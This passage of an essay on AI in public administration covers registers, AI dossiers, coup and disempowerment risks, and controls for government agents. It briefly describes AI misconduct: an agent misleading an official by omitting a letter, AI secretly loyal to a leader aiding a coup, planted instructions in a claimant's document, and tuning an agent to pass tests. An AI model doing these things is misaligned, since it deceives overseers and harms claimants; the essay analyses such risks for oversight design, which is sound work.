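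In November 2025, Canada published a register of more than 400 federal AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found people can see a system in the register but cannot use the register to challenge it. The directive separately requires departments to tell people how to contest automated decisions, so this criticism applies only to the register. The government could link each entry to the right appeal form. Even without those links, a legislator could use the register to decide which minister to question.

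### Could AI make government easier to inspect?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could help the people who oversee government as much as it helps the agencies. Governments need experts to manage complex technology, but courts, legislators and voters find it hard to check experts' work. American law has responded by requiring agencies to provide more records and reasons, which eventually became hard to follow too. For example, a recent revision of the limit on fine soot took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

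The Supreme Court has tried to make government simpler by concentrating responsibility. In June 2026 it ended the ninety-year-old precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks this makes it clearer whom to blame but loses expertise. With AI, a legislator's assistant could instead search the 700,000 comments and check which assumptions the soot limit depends on.

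Caputo proposes three legal changes:

- a "Model and System Dossier" that records the purpose, tests, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an official action
- a trigger that requires a new public process when a model update in effect changes the rule
- more deference from courts to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards

In Hallam's city, the dossier would show that the vendor replaced the model in April and that nobody tested the new one. The dossier requirement would cover more systems than M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI, since only 445 of the 3,611 federal AI uses reported for 2025 were high-impact. The trigger is harder to apply, because the city would have to test the update to learn that it skips handwriting and therefore matters. The city should therefore test every update and use the public process only for those that change results.

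Caputo's proposal assumes that agencies will keep good records, which the IRS did not do. But unlike M-25-21, it would reward agencies that do, because an agency with a good audit would be more likely to win in court.

It also assumes that the overseers' AI will read those records accurately. An assistant that omits a crucial page from a dossier could mislead a legislator just as the agent misled Osei. The risk is smaller if the legislator uses AI to find questions and then reads the relevant pages. The humanities case supports Caputo somewhat, because the DOGE staff's prompt and ChatGPT's answers gave the judge unusually plain evidence of the government's motive. But more careful officials would have worded the prompt differently, and the exchange was exposed only through a lawsuit.

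Deferring to audits could also hurt individuals. A system that handles 99 per cent of claims correctly might pass an audit even though Hallam's claim is among the 1 per cent it gets wrong. Courts could defer to the city's choice of system and still examine her claim afresh.

### Who would refuse an unlawful order?

A complete dossier might show that the mayor had told the agent to close every claim from a district that voted against him, but it would not stop the agent from closing them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a much larger version of this danger. Leaders who want to seize power illegally need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse, delay or tell a reporter. If AI does their work, a leader needs fewer people to agree. The paper describes three risks: AI built to be loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties,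 and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their governments without a coup. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service. If AI supplied most of the work and revenue, governments would have less reason to listen, even if nobody planned it and elections continued.

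People sometimes refuse unlawful orders. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, a special forces commander testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament. But many officials comply when an unlawful order looks like routine administration. Robodebt ran for four years although government lawyers had doubted it from the start. Officials therefore can't be relied on to reject a bad formula, though their refusal can be decisive against a flagrant abuse of power.

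AI would not necessarily obey. ChatGPT applied an unconstitutional test to hundreds of grants, but companies also train models to refuse some requests. Davidson and colleagues want governments to use AI that will not help with a coup. Such a system might refuse more consistently than an official who fears for her job. But a leader who can dismiss an official can also rewrite an agent's instructions or choose a more obedient model. Officials are also losing protection for other reasons. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule lets the US government move some policy officials into posts where it can dismiss them at will.

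The claim that citizens lose power when their government no longer depends on them economically is the hardest to test, because no country yet runs mainly on AI. The nearest comparison is with states funded mainly by oil, which need little tax from their citizens. Many are undemocratic, but researchers disagree about how far oil is the cause, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Governments also pay pensions to people who no longer work, partly because those people vote. Losing economic importance might therefore weaken citizens without making them powerless, as long as elections and courts still work.

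Current evidence does not suggest that this is close in the United States. Most reported federal uses were still pilots or had not started, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The effect would be hard to detect in the UAE, which plans to use agents across half of government services, because the country already levies no personal income tax and has never had a fully elected legislature.

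The two arguments are compatible, because easier inspection helps people discover abuse, while refusal can prevent it. A government could keep people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as those that control force, detention or the mass withdrawal of benefits. Hallam's city could require two officials from different departments to approve any instruction that would close more than 100 claims at once.

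### Controls built for agents

That rule works only if the software enforces it. The city could let the agent read the address register and draft letters but make it technically unable to close a claim or change its own permissions. An outsider who slipped instructions into a claimant's document could then do less damage. Limited permissions would not have protected Hallam, though, because the agent harmed her by leaving a letter out of a summary.

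Each agent also needs its own account, linked to the official who authorised the task. If the agent works through Osei's account, the log will show Osei as having searched the register and sent the email. A separate account lets an auditor see who did what, and lets the city cancel the agent's access without locking Osei out.

Someone independent of the department and the vendor, such as the city auditor, should hold the action log so that nobody can quietly edit it after a complaint. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that National Archives guidance from August 2026 tells American agencies to preserve AI material that they rely on in decisions or use for official business. They need not keep unused search results or commercial software that they have not significantly modified. Archiving every version of ChatGPT would be impractical, but without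 the old version an auditor may be unable to rerun the model behind a past decision. The agency should therefore test each version while the vendor still offers it and save the results.

Someone outside the housing department should also have the power to suspend the agent, because the department depends on it to meet its targets and will be slow to switch it off. The council could let the auditor suspend the agent for 14 days if a random check finds errors in more than 5 per cent of files. Any extension would require a council vote. The city would need enough trained staff to process urgent claims during a suspension, or the auditor would also hesitate to order one.

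Standard tests are a poor guide to whether the council should buy the agent. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. No benchmark met all the paper's criteria, which were to test a whole process, use realistic tasks, reflect public-sector work, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. A language model helped sort the papers, so the count may contain some errors, though experts validated the method.

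Hallam's city could build its own test from 500 old claims that experienced officials have decided again from the original documents. The set should include handwritten letters, outdated addresses and loans. The agent would handle each claim several times, from the first letter to the recommendation, because its behaviour varies. The city would record wrong refusals, the cost per claim and any differences between groups. Caseworkers would handle the same claims for comparison. The city should keep the files secret from the vendor so that nobody can tune the agent to pass.

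Voters will rarely choose a council because of its benefits software, and they often hear about failures too late. The Pentagon, for example, held back its report on the Minab strike until after the midterm elections. If the city had to publish its test results and the auditor's error rates before each annual budget vote, an opposition councillor could ask, while there was still time to change the contract, why 1,000 households had wrongly lost their rent money.
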